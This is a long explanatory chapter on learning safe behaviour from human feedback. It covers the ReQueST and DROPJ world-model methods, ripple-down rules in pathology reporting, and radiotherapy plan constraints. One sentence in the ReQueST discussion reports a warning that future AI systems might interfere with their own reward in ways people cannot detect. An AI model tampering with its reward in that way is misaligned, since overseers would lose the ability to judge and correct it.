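ReQueST first learns a world model from recorded behaviour. It then composes clips inside that model and asks the user to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral. It looks for four kinds of clip:

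- clips on which several versions of the reward model disagree
- clips that the current reward model scores very highly
- clips that it scores very low
- clips unlike any the user has already labelled

A high-scoring clip the user dislikes is much like a false admission, while a low-scoring clip the user finds harmless is more like a false exclusion.

An informative clip can also be nonsense, such as a car that jumps across the track. ReQueST therefore searches for the clip τ that maximises

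J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

J(τ) measures how informative the clip is expected to be, p(τ) is its probability under the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. The best λ varied by task. The most realistic clips worked best in a car-racing game, but in a simple navigation task ReQueST had to be able to place the agent anywhere on the map.

In that task, the agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It always started far from the trap, in the corner, during training and close to the trap during the test. ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap. Methods that learned only from actual behaviour recognised none of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

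Reddy and colleagues designed the task to show this difference. When the test began in the same corner as the training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods. They programmed the physics of the task by hand, so this result didn't depend on a learned simulator. All the users were simulated and always gave the correct label.

### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried ReQueST with paid contractors. An agent in a 3D arena had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model. The judgments took only ten hours in total. Contractors watched short simulated clips and drew a curve under each to show how good or bad every moment was.

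The finished agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning program collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors exploring the arena.

The contractors had instructions to draw the curve higher as the agent approached an apple and below zero near the edge, so they didn't have to work out what they wanted. The study shows that people can pass on a judgment by drawing curves, but it doesn't show that the method picks up judgments nobody had thought of.

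Even with these simple instructions, an agent that maximised the curve would walk up to an apple and stand there, because eating the apple makes it disappear. Rahtz and colleagues added a written rule to fix this. It gives 100 extra points whenever the predicted reward is at least 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which usually means that the agent has eaten an apple.

### How DROPJ works

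ReQueST's search for informative clips is slow, and the user has to wait. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) propose DROPJ, a method that lets a person produce the clips by driving. They tested it on the same kind of car-racing game and on a harder version with potholes and other cars.

1. **Learn a world model.** The researchers recorded 600 drives in the original game, or 800 for the hardest version. A neural network learned to compress each image into a few dozen numbers and to predict how those numbers change when the car steers, accelerates or brakes.
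2. **Drive inside it.** A person uses the arrow keys to drive in the simulated game, and deliberately makes some mistakes, such as running onto the grass. Ten drives of about 30 seconds were enough for the basic track.
3. **Collect preferences and justifications.** The system shows two short clips from these drives. The person says whether each is safe and, if both are, which is better. The answers train the reward model.
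4. **Plan with the learned reward.** The car considers 15 possible sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict their outcomes, and picks the one with the highest total reward. It carries out the first four actions and then plans again.

The third step converts each answer into a label μ between 0 and 1, where 1 means a complete preference for clip 1. The label depends on a weight w_s for preferences based on safety and a default weight w_def for preferences based on any other reason. On the basic track, the main experiment used w_s = 1 and w_def = 0.75.

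| Is clip 1 safe? | Is clip 2 safe? | Preferred clip | Label μ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (not asked) | w_s | 1 |
| No | Yes | (not asked) | 1 − w_s | 0 |
| No | No | (not asked) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 1 | w_def | 0.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Clip 2 | 1 − w_def | 0.25 |
| Yes | Yes | Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose that in clip 1 the car creeps round a bend, and in clip 2 it goes faster but ends up on the grass. The half-trained reward model gives clip 1 a total of 2 points and clip 2 a total of 3. The method converts these totals into a predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1:

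p = e² / (e² + e³) ≈ 0.27

The person says only clip 1 is safe, so μ is 1 and the prediction is off by 0.73. Training changes the reward in proportion to this error. If both clips had been safe and the person had liked clip 1 better, μ would have been 0.75 and the error 0.48. The safety answer therefore changes the reward about one and a half times as much.

A label of 1 also keeps increasing clip 1's lead, however large it gets, while a label of 0.75 stops increasing it at about 1.1 points.

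Kazantzidis and colleagues present a proof that justifications make the reward model prioritise safety. The argument shows only that justifications strengthen the push towards safety during training. It does not limit how often the finished car will leave the road.

The table also can't rank two unsafe clips. A car that touches the grass and one that drives deep into it both count as unsafe, so the pair is labelled 0.5, meaning equal. If one clip showed a car leaving the road and the other showed one returning to it, the labeller was supposed to skip the question, because labelling them equal might mislead the reward model.

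### What an hour of answers achieved

After 500 comparisons, which took about 66 minutes, the DROPJ car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences without justifications. It slowed down for bends that the others took too fast. These results are encouraging but limited, because one person gave most of the feedback and the original video game stood in for the real world.

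DROPJ's caution meant that it covered significantly less track than the version that used plain preferences and allowed ties. The researchers suggest that plain preferences may be better suited to racing, and DROPJ may be better suited to driving in a city centre.

Driving in the simulator also saved a lot of time. ReQueST took more than three minutes to compose each clip, so the user of its best model would have waited about four hours, while DROPJ's user drove for five minutes. The clips from driving also seemed to produce better performance, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

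A second person answered the same questions. Among the questions neither person skipped, the two disagreed on about 2% of comparisons that involved an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. The car trained on the second person's answers had a grass rate of zero over ten drives. This is weak evidence of safety, because a car that left the road on one drive in four would still have about a 6% chance of staying on it for all ten.

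DROPJ tolerated mistakes about style much better than mistakes about safety. Performance fell only a little when the researchers changed 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips, but the method broke down when they changed more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips.

### Avoiding potholes by driving on the grass

When the track has several hazards, each has its own weight, and the most serious hazard in a pair of clips determines the label. If clip 1 is safe and the car in clip 2 hits a pothole, a pothole weight of 0.95 gives a label of 0.95. Small changes to these weights had visible effects.

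| Hazards besides grass | Weight reduced | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | Potholes, from 1 to 0.95 | The car almost never left the road but hit more potholes |
| Potholes | Grass, from 1 to 0.95 | The car nearly always avoided potholes but drove on the grass more |
| Potholes and cars | Grass, from 1 to 0.98 | The car hit no other cars and very few potholes, but drove on the grass more |
| Potholes and cars | Other cars, from 1 to 0.98 | The car rarely touched the grass but hit more cars and slightly more potholes |

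The extra potholes in the last row were a side effect of collisions, which often knocked the car into a pothole. Lowering the pothole weight also caused collisions, because other cars ran into the car when it slowed down in a pothole. Reducing the weight for grass or potholes to about 0.6 hurt performance too, since the car got lost off the road or stuck in potholes.

A person who sets these weights is deciding how much driving on grass to accept to avoid one more pothole, but can't read that trade-off from the numbers. The researchers had to train each car and watch it drive to see how the weights affected its behavior.

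### A learned reward or a written constraint

A learned reward's main advantage is that it can capture judgments that nobody states. On the track with potholes and cars, the labeller tended to mark down clips in which the car was heading for an obstacle, even if it hadn't hit anything by the end. These answers counted as default preferences, not safety ones, but the researchers think they made the car safer. Neither labeller had to specify a safe distance, but the second labeller's car drove slightly closer to the grass, probably because that person had accepted more borderline cases.

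A constraint such as "the car is never on the grass" covers only what somebody wrote, so it doesn't require the car to slow down near the edge. But an engineer can read it, change it and check it with a program, although Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what formal constraints allow.

Nobody can read a learned reward in this way. Kazantzidis and colleagues learned something about theirs by changing the colours of the track. The car coped when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both did. The likely reason is that the reward model had learned to prefer grey to green. A reward trained on clips of Ward 4 might likewise depend on the colour of its floor, and the nurse's answers would give no sign of this. (A written constraint about grass would also need software that recognises grass, but an engineer could test that separately.)

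The reward also doesn't rule out any plan. The planner picks the best of its 15 options, so enough progress along the track can make up for a moment on the grass. If all 15 leave the road, it still picks one, whereas a planner with a strict constraint would report that it had no acceptable plan. This flexibility can help when the robot has to take urgent blood through a ward at night, but only if the reward model gives the delivery enough weight.

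*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes combining the two. A warehouse robot would have a formal specification, such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions". Software would convert it into a reward for the robot to learn from, and a verifier would check the robot's behaviour against the original specification. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own. The method would make the reward easier to trust, but the specification would again contain only what somebody had put into words.

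A labeller can reject a clip for a reason they can't explain, and this informal veto still affects the car through the learned reward. But it is only one of hundreds of answers, and the finished car may do what the labeller rejected. Once the car is driving, it chooses a new plan every four steps without showing it to a person.

### Harms the simulator doesn't show

These judgments all depend on the simulator, just as the proofs in Guaranteed Safe AI depend on a world model. Delgrange gives the example of a robot that trains mostly in a warehouse's main corridor and then finds a shortcut. The robot has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it, so its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe. A reviewer would see a clip of an empty passage and have no reason to object.

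More data from the shortcut would help with the forklifts, but a model can also fail to represent a hazard that is in its data. DROPJ's world model compresses each image of the basic track from more than 20,000 values to 32. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, warns that such compression can drop a hazard while preserving most of the image. It adds that a predicted image can look realistic even when the model is wrong about what an action would cause. Planning makes such errors more dangerous, because a planner tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically.

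Sometimes the display doesn't clearly show what the reviewer has to judge. In one of the comparison methods Kazantzidis and colleagues tested, the user had to say whether the car had reached a new section of track. The simulated images didn't show the sections clearly, so the user had to guess from clues such as how hard the car was accelerating.

People can use their own knowledge to fill some gaps in a world model. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording of a fall, trained a new world model and collected new judgments, and the resulting agent was about as safe as before. Even without falls in the training data, the contractors could still mark down clips in which the agent approached the edge. This works only if danger has visible warning signs. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor shows no sign of danger before it lets go.

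It also requires a reviewer who recognises the danger. The researchers consider this a reasonable assumption for current tasks, but warn that future AI systems might interfere with their own reward in ways that people can't detect.

### Objections to things that wouldn't happen

Learned simulators can also show objects that don't exist. In another of the 3D tasks, the agent had to avoid touching certain red blocks. If these weren't in view at the start, the world model placed imaginary ones around the arena. A reviewer who saw the agent hit an imaginary block would object to a collision that would never happen.

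The damage depends on what the system does with the objection. A reward model can correctly learn from an imaginary collision that hitting blocks is bad, but an engineer who responds by banning the route creates a false exclusion. A learned reward has a similar problem, because the car plans with the same faulty world model and may swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there.

DROPJ's labellers could skip any question in which the simulation had gone wrong. Of the 600 comparisons both labellers saw, both skipped 172 because of such errors, ambiguous clips or other problems. They sometimes disagreed about whether an error was serious enough to justify skipping the question. The tracks with obstacles produced more errors and more skipped questions. Skipping keeps bad answers out of the training data, but the reward model then has less feedback on the situations the simulator handles worst.

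The simulator doesn't have to be accurate in every respect, because recognizing that driving on grass is bad doesn't require a precise simulation of a bend. When the researchers trained a simulator on 25 recorded drives instead of 600, it could barely reproduce bends, yet the DROPJ car still stayed on the road fairly well. With only ten drives, performance collapsed.

Before deploying the finished agent, developers could run it in the simulator and watch for accidents. Rahtz and colleagues wanted to do this, but their world model didn't stay coherent for a whole episode or match the real arena closely enough. Delgrange would have the verifier mark parts of the world model as uncertified where there is too little data. The same mark on a clip could warn a reviewer that a passage that looks empty may not be.

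Even an accurate clip may be too short. DROPJ's comparisons cover 20 steps of driving, which is enough to see a car leave the road. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that users may be unable to judge behaviour whose effects take much longer to appear, such as a series of drug treatments.

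## Pathology reporting: rules added each time an expert disagreed

In the early 1990s, pathologists in Sydney began writing a short rule for similar cases when they disagreed with a computer's comment on a blood test. These rules are easier to read than a learned reward. Laboratories have used the method ever since, on many millions of reports, so it offers a much longer record of objections than a user study can.

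### A thyroid system that became hard to maintain

The method grew out of GARVAN-ES1, an expert system at the Garvan Institute of Medical Research. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from specialists. GARVAN-ES1 went into routine use in 1984 and interpreted about six thousand thyroid tests a year. It eventually had about 650 rules for sixty diagnoses, and because the rules affected each other, each correction risked causing errors in cases the system had handled well.

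Compton and Jansen (1990), in *Diabetes expert systems*, blamed the engineers' practice of storing experts' explanations as general truths. They claim that experts never report how they reach a decision, but justify why it is correct. The justification varies with the context, and it is accurate and adequate in that context.

For example, a pathologist might tell a student that a patient has an underactive thyroid because one hormone is high. The same pathologist might tell a colleague who suspects a passing illness that the hormone was just as high three months ago. Both answers are good, but neither is a procedure for diagnosing the next patient. Likewise, the night nurse said "it will wake people" to an engineer who wanted to know what was wrong with a route, but she might have given a surgeon a different reason.

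Compton and Jansen's remedy was ripple-down rules. The pathologist only has to give a feature that separates this case from an earlier one, rather than a general rule, and the program uses that feature only in that context.

### One blood test and two exceptions

Thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH) makes the thyroid work harder, so a high level usually means the thyroid is producing too little hormone. The threshold of 4.3 in this example comes from laboratory rules quoted in Compton's *Auto-Validation with RippleDown* (2013); the patients are invented.

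Patient A has a TSH of 12 and takes no medication. The pathologist writes the first rule, and the system stores her case with it:

- **Rule 1:** if TSH is above 4.3, write "Suggests an underactive thyroid."

Patient B has a TSH of 9, and the system adds the same comment. The pathologist rejects it because patient B has taken thyroxine, the replacement hormone, for years, and her doctor already knows about her thyroid problem. The system lists the differences between the patients: B has a lower TSH, takes thyroxine and is 26 years older. The pathologist picks thyroxine use.

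- **Exception to rule 1:** if the patient takes thyroxine, write "The dose may be too low."

Patient C also takes thyroxine and has a TSH of 9, but she started only two weeks ago, and TSH takes several weeks to settle. The pathologist rejects the comment about the dose. This time the system compares C with B, and the pathologist picks the starting date as the difference between them.

- **Exception to that exception:** if the patient started less than six weeks ago, write "Too early to judge the dose. Repeat the test."

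The program considers an exception only after the rule above it has applied. It never considers either exception for a patient on thyroxine with a very low TSH, so the pathologist didn't have to think about such patients when writing the exceptions.

The system also stores the case that prompted each rule and refuses any new rule that would change the conclusion for a stored case, as Compton, Preston and colleagues explain in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. A later version can attach several comments to one report, so a new rule could affect any stored case. The software therefore shows the expert conflicting cases one at a time, and experts usually have a precise enough rule after two or three. The check doesn't cover cases that the system handled correctly but didn't store.

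It also doesn't establish that the expert picked the right feature. The system would have accepted "over 60" too, because that also separates patient B from patient A. The travel agent in Savannah made the same kind of mistake when it attributed a choice to a restaurant's rating instead of its price.

Ripple-down rules avoid one weakness of the basic refinement loop, which is that people never see a good plan if the specification forbids it. The rules don't affect which blood samples arrive, so a pathologist who reads every report can notice missing comments as well as wrong ones. An exception can then restore a comment that an earlier rule removed.

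### How many rules the laboratories needed

The Garvan researchers first rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in the new form. It needed about 550 rules, which were simpler than the old ones, and the researchers could write ten an hour instead of about two a day.

The first system in routine use was PEIRS, which commented on chemical pathology results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. According to *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, the laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, and PEIRS commented on about 100 of them. A pathologist checked the comments. A trainee pathologist wrote about 2,000 rules, about 200 of them before the system went live. The rules averaged one or two conditions each.

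PEIRS ended because a new hospital information system couldn't exchange cases with it. By then, some of its creators had moved towards a commercial version, which their company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, sells as RippleDown. The company's documents list more than 800 knowledge bases (sets of rules for one area of testing) at over 90 sites, with over 28 million reports a year. The largest knowledge base has about 16,000 rules. Most of the figures since PEIRS come from the company or from Compton, who owns a small share of it.

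A pathologist typically needs a minute or two to add a rule, partly because they have already noticed the feature that makes the comment wrong, as *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* points out. Those times are therefore weak evidence of how long a rule would take when the pathologist objects but can't name such a feature.

One knowledge base grew to 3,000 rules over eight years. Its experts spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. At two minutes a rule, that would be roughly 840 rules in the first year and up to 300 in each later year, which fits the total quite well. The additions slowed a lot but didn't stop. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) also found from the company's logs that experts went on adding rules for years, and did so quickly regardless of the size or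 age of the knowledge base.

Experts may have kept adding rules because rare combinations of results take years to turn up, because laboratories introduce new tests and treatments, or because experts change their minds about what advice is useful. The published totals don't separate these causes.

### Most objections never became rules

Compton's 2013 paper, which the company published, covers about 7.5 million reports from 185 knowledge bases in 12 laboratories, logged between April and September 2011. His percentages imply the following for every 10,000 reports:

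| What happened | Reports |
|---|---|
| The laboratory released the report without anyone reading it | 8,540 |
| Somebody checked the report | 1,460 |
| The checker changed it | about 140 |
| The change led to a new rule | about 5 |

Only 3.5% of the changes produced a rule. Compton gives several reasons. Some comments were notes to the laboratory staff, such as a request to check a suspect result, and the staff were supposed to delete them. Trainees liked to reword comments in their own style. A comment could also be medically correct but unsuitable for a particular patient or doctor.

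This last group matters most for the informal veto. The checker knew the comment was wrong for this recipient and changed it without having to formulate a rule for such recipients. Nobody counted how many changes were of this kind.

Compton treats the number of new rules as the best measure of genuine errors. This avoids counting trivial edits, but it also leaves out every sound objection that an expert couldn't turn into a rule or didn't think worth the trouble. Laboratories evidently differed in how often their experts turned changes into rules. One laboratory wrote detailed letters about bone density. It read all its reports and changed 2.5% of them, and its experts wrote rules for 53% of those changes.

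### How the laboratories reduced their checking

RippleDown lets the pathologist relax checking for one type of report at a time. The software counts how often a comment has gone out unchanged, and once the pathologist trusts the comment enough, they set the percentage of reports to release automatically. At 90%, the software releases nine out of ten such reports and holds a random tenth for someone to read. Different sections of a report can have different percentages, so a laboratory might check recommendations more often than background information. Pathologists can also write rules that always send certain results to a person.

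Compton follows one knowledge base through this process. At first its laboratory released no reports automatically, but it released 14% after about 2,000 cases, 40% after 4,000 and 80% after 8,000. Checkers initially changed about 7% of the reports. After seven new rules, this rate fell almost to zero. It rose again when automatic release reached about 50%, and the experts wrote 43 more rules.

Later the rejection rate fell to zero without any new rules. Compton suggests that the staff had decided their small changes weren't worth making. If so, the objections stopped because the reviewers lowered their standards. From the rejection rate alone, this would look just like saturation.

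In 23 knowledge bases with data from the start, experts had written an average of 12 rules by the end of the last month of full checking. Three months later they had written an average of 26, and the laboratories were releasing 77% of reports unread. So more than half of the rules were written after checking had begun to decrease.

Over those three months, people also changed a larger share of the reports they checked. Compton attributes this to laboratories automating the reliable comments first, so that doubtful ones make up more of what is left. That is reasonable, and it means the reduced checking at least targeted the right reports.

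His overall conclusion is weaker. He reports that the system gave appropriate advice in 98.5% of cases, because people changed only about 1.5% of all reports. But nobody read 85.4% of them, and the calculation counts every unread report as correct. Random checks do provide some evidence about those. If one comment in a thousand is wrong and the laboratory reads one in ten, a checker will see the first mistake after about 10,000 reports on average, by which time about nine others will have gone out. (A random sample can put a statistical limit on the rate of such mistakes, but only among cases like those in the sample.)

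RippleDown lacks a study like the one De Smet and colleagues did on Valab, an older program that decides whether laboratory results can be released without a person reading them first. As Compton recounts, seven experts judged 591 blood reports, and Valab had released 29% of the reports that their consensus would have held back. One expert would have released 75% of the reports and another 95%, so a laboratory's error rate depends partly on which expert it asks.

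### Cases unlike anything the rules have seen

According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017), an expert will review every "first-of-a-kind" report before release, after which the laboratory may automate the release of identical reports. If "identical" refers to the report's wording, a report that gives a very unusual patient a familiar comment could be released without review.

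Compton, Preston and colleagues give an old and possibly invented example in which an expert system concludes from a male patient's hormone levels that he is pregnant, because nobody has told it that men don't become pregnant. A trainee who knew much less about hormones would notice the mistake at once.

They tried to make the program flag unusual cases for review. For each rule, the program recorded the range of every measurement among the patients the rule had applied to. When the rule applied to a new patient with a value outside one of those ranges, the program issued a warning, even if the rule didn't mention that measurement. For example, a rule about pregnancy that had only applied to women would produce a warning the first time it applied to a man.

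To test this, they built a knowledge base from scratch using 21,822 thyroid cases. In place of the expert, a program corrected mistakes using rules learned from the same data. When it corrected every mistake, the warnings caught 92% of them. When it corrected only the mistakes that came with a warning, as would happen if people stopped reading the other reports, the warnings caught 86%. Mistakes without a warning then made up 0.4% of all cases, and people would have had to check about 17% of the reports.

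This is a good result for such a simple method. The researchers examined 47 of the missed cases, and nearly all were patients whose results were almost normal. Each value was slightly abnormal but familiar, and only the combination called for a different conclusion. The warnings also missed 28% of the mistakes on tic-tac-toe positions, where a square is informative only in combination with the others.

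An earlier trial with a human expert and 600 rules went better in that the warnings missed nothing, but about 40% of cases produced an unnecessary warning. The expert found most of these easy to dismiss. For instance, a TSH higher than any seen before is no reason to doubt that a thyroid is underactive. Compton and colleagues proposed a second set of rules to cancel such warnings, but hadn't tested it.

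### Philosophers on judgment that rules can't capture

In *Ripple Down Rules*, Compton later summarizes his 1990 work with Jansen and makes a stronger claim, that experts can never explain how they reach a conclusion. Watching experts maintain one thyroid system might show that they didn't explain themselves, but not that they couldn't, so he needs a philosophical argument for the stronger claim. Several such arguments exist, and they don't all support the same conclusion.

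The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we know more than we can tell. For example, we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd but can't say how we recognise it. He thought we rely on many details while attending to the whole, and can't list those details just by trying harder.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus applied a related idea to expert systems in *Mind over Machine* (1986). They thought beginners follow rules, while experts respond to a whole situation because they have met many like it. In their view, an expert who has to state rules falls back on a beginner's way of thinking, so a program built from those rules shouldn't perform as well as the expert. According to *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition*, Hubert Dreyfus held that symbolic descriptions fundamentally cannot reproduce human knowledge, because it depends on context.

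In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell discusses moral judgment through the example of a kind person who tries to write down everything that kindness requires. He thinks that however careful the code is, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically seems wrong. This happens because the person's understanding of kindness was never equivalent to a code, not because they have changed their mind.

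In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist of science Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Relational* knowledge is what people could state but don't, for example because they keep it secret or don't realise that the listener lacks it. *Somatic* knowledge depends on the body and brain, like balancing on a bicycle. A rider can't use the physics of balance as instructions, but a machine might. *Collective* knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living there. His example is knowing when drivers in a particular city will give way. He saw no way for machines to acquire this kind without taking part in social life.

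### Testing the arguments against the laboratory record

Polanyi's point is compatible with what the laboratories did. A pathologist who can't explain how they recognised a wrong comment can still add a rule, as long as they can find one feature that separates two patients. Thousands of such features can reproduce many of the pathologist's conclusions without describing how the pathologist thinks. Polanyi's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a rule-based system to fail on routine cases. These systems mostly didn't fail on the reports that people read.

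The Dreyfus brothers made a claim about performance, which could in principle be tested against the record. In a proper comparison, pathologists would write comments on a set of patients without seeing the system's comments, and other experts would judge both. The RippleDown figures show only how often a busy checker left a comment unchanged, and a checker may accept a comment that is worse than the one they would have written.

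Laboratory reports are also a fairly easy case for rules. PEIRS worked from up to five columns of results, and the Dreyfus brothers accepted that computers can do well on tasks with a clear structure. When a pathologist reads a potassium level, an instrument has already made the measurement. The nurse who had trouble explaining how a patient looks in dim light was judging the patient by eye, before there were any numbers to work from.

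New exceptions kept appearing in the 3,000-rule knowledge base for eight years, as they should if McDowell's argument extends to pathology. But a very long finite list of rare conditions would produce the same pattern, and so would ordinary changes in medicine. A year without new rules wouldn't have refuted him either, because it would have shown only that the laboratory's rules suited that year's patients.

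Collins's distinctions are the most useful here because they suggest which objections will become rules. The pathologist knew that the starting date of patient C's thyroxine mattered but had no reason to mention it until the system made a mistake, which makes this relational knowledge. Ripple-down rules collect this kind of knowledge very well. Knowing that a certain doctor will misread a blunt comment is closer to collective knowledge, and changes made for reasons like that often produced no rule. The match is only suggestive, because a laboratory could write a rule about a particular doctor, and most of the changes may have been trivial.

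The record shows that people can write rules an expert will accept for most ordinary cases without a complete account of the expert's judgment, and can keep correcting those rules for years with little effort. We can't tell from it whether the rules would handle an unprecedented case, since such cases are rare in any log and a laboratory that releases most reports unread may not notice one. Researchers could learn more by having several pathologists read a sample of automatically released reports, some chosen at random and some because the patient's combination of results was new.

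Even a good result from that test would carry over only partly to the delivery robot. The mix of patients doesn't depend on the laboratory's rules, so a gap in the rules that involves only rare cases affects few reports. But a planner searches the options its rules permit, and if a gap contains the fastest route, the planner may use it every night.

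## Radiotherapy planning: numerical constraints with a physician who can still refuse

In radiotherapy departments, a computer searches for a treatment plan that satisfies a written list of numerical constraints. A radiation oncologist, the physician responsible for the treatment, then approves or refuses the plan. A physician normally still looks at every plan, whereas pathology laboratories came to release most of their reports unread.

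### Limits on dose and volume

Radiation strong enough to kill a tumour also harms healthy tissue, and many tumours lie beside an organ the patient needs. Planners outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. They add a margin around the tumour, partly because the patient's position varies slightly between sessions. The tumour and its margin make up the planning target volume.

A dose-volume constraint limits how much of an organ may receive a certain dose, measured in gray (Gy). If V60 is the share of the rectum that receives at least 60 Gy, one such constraint is:

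V60 ≤ 3%

This limit comes from the prostate planning instructions in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors in fully automated radiotherapy plans?* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026). The instructions set seven limits for the rectum alone, from 80% of its volume at 24 Gy to 3% at 60 Gy, and most also have a stricter preferred value. The target has minimum doses instead, such as 57 Gy to at least 98% of the prostate target.

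A program can easily check such limits, but V60 doesn't show where in the rectum the 3% is. The value is the same whether the 3% is scattered or all in one place, and an oncologist looking at the scan may care about the difference.

### Turning one complaint into tighter limits

The planner is usually a medical physicist or a dosimetrist, who specializes in designing treatment plans. According to *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment Among Radiation Oncologists* (Cagni, Botti and colleagues, 2021), planners produce several drafts but generally show the oncologist only one, or sometimes two. If the oncologist asks for changes, the planner adjusts the limits and runs the optimizer again.

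Wang, Xiao and Chang (2026), in *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy*, gave the planner's part of this exchange to a language model. In their worked example, a plan for a patient with head and neck cancer gives slightly too much radiation to several organs. The researchers, playing the physician, ask for lower doses to four of them without any loss of coverage of the tumour. The model proposes these changes:

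| Organ | Dose in the rejected plan (Gy) | Old limit (Gy) | New limit (Gy) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left optic nerve (maximum) | 54.6 | 54 | 48.5 | 1 → 1.5 |
| Optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross (maximum) | 54.5 | 54 | 51.3 | 1 → 1.1 |
| Left lens (maximum) | 10.1 | 10 | 9.5 | 1 → 1.1 |
| Left parotid, a salivary gland (mean) | 27.9 | 27.9 | 23.7 | 1 → 1.67 |

These limits are targets that the optimizer can miss, and the weight determines how heavily it penalizes a miss. The model also raises the weight on the tumour's minimum dose from 2 to 2.2 to protect coverage. It then prompts the user to confirm the changes before the optimizer runs.

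The complaint contained no numbers, so the model had to find some. An earlier plan for the same patient had used a limit of 26.46 Gy for the optic nerve, but its coverage of the tumour was poor. The model therefore moved a fifth of the way towards that limit:

0.8 × 54 + 0.2 × 26.46 ≈ 48.5

Nothing in the request determines that fraction. A physician would have to look at the next plan to find out whether the fraction was a good choice.

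Before Wang and colleagues trained the model for this work, its changes were cruder. It set the weight for all four organs to 2 without considering what had worked in earlier plans. It also capped the dose at 66 Gy in part of the tumour that had to receive at least 67.32 Gy, so no plan could meet both limits. The researchers report better trade-offs after training, but they tested the system on only eight plans and wrote the instructions themselves.

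Their planner can also respond to a complaint about where the dose falls by marking out the region that receives too much radiation and setting a limit for that region alone. This solves the problem for one patient, much as banning one route solved the night nurse's problem. The region can't serve as a general rule because the next patient's anatomy is different.

### Refusing plans that meet every hard limit

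Cagni and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether such limits capture what physicians want. They asked all five oncologists and four physicists who treated head and neck cancer in one Italian department to score 65 plans for 15 patients. The reviewers didn't know how each plan was made. A score of 1 or 2 out of 7 meant the plan was unacceptable.

Each patient had a plan that the department had used for treatment. The researchers also generated plans from a "wish-list" of hard constraints and ranked objectives, which they had written with input from all nine reviewers. For a third group of plans, they kept the hard constraints but shuffled the priorities of many of the objectives. All 65 plans met the hard constraints.

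| Type of plan | Number of plans | Average share rejected by a reviewer | Range across reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to treat the patient | 15 | 14.8% | 0–33% |
| Generated from the shared wish-list | 15 | 4.4% | 0–13% |
| Generated with shuffled priorities | 35 | 26.7% | 9–49% |

(The paper calls these shares medians, but they match averages over the nine reviewers.)

The last two rows are the most informative. Both groups of plans obeyed the same hard constraints, yet reviewers rejected those with shuffled priorities about six times as often. The researchers also varied the number of beams in that group, which may explain part of the difference. Much of the reviewers' judgment nevertheless seems to have concerned the balance among the remaining objectives. The department could write down a good deal of that balance, since its wish-list produced plans that reviewers seldom refused.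 (The wish-list plans also did better than the plans used in treatment, but that difference in rejections could be chance.)

The reviewers could also choose the most urgent improvement for each plan. They most often chose a better fit between the radiation and the target, and lower doses to organs such as the salivary glands, jaw and larynx. They made these choices for acceptable plans too, so the choices aren't a list of reasons for refusal.

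The reviewers lacked clinical information about the patients, which may have made some treatment plans look worse than they were. They also saw three or five plans for a patient side by side, and a plan that would have passed on its own may have looked unacceptable next to a better one. Cagni and colleagues take this as a warning about ordinary practice, where a plan is extremely difficult to evaluate without alternatives. An oncologist who sees only one plan may approve it because they don't know what else was possible.

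Planners also change plans that already meet the written goals. In *Parallel/Opposed*, a published debate about automated planning, Cardenas, Harms and Wang (2026) discuss a study by Bakx and colleagues of 50 machine-generated breast cancer plans. Of these, 37 met every goal, and dosimetrists still adjusted 35% of those. Harms thinks this shows that plan review needs a qualitative element. Cardenas replies that such tweaking adds variation and rework without necessarily improving care. Their disagreement can't be settled from these figures, which don't show whether the adjusted plans were better for the patients.

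Harms gives a clearer reason to depart from standard limits. A patient with interstitial lung disease may need a lower lung dose than usual, even if the plan then protects other organs somewhat less. If the template doesn't account for this disease, a plan can meet every limit in it and still be wrong for the patient.

### How far reviewers disagree

A department can't write one specification that matches everyone's judgment if its reviewers disagree about which plans are acceptable. In the Italian study, the typical pair of reviewers agreed on whether a plan was acceptable 78.5% of the time. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most plans were acceptable to most reviewers. On average, reviewers rejected 18.8% of plans, and two reviewers who each rejected plans at random at that rate would agree about 69% of the time.

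For 15 of the 65 plans, at least one reviewer would have delivered the plan straight away while another called it unacceptable. Oncologists agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with physicists.

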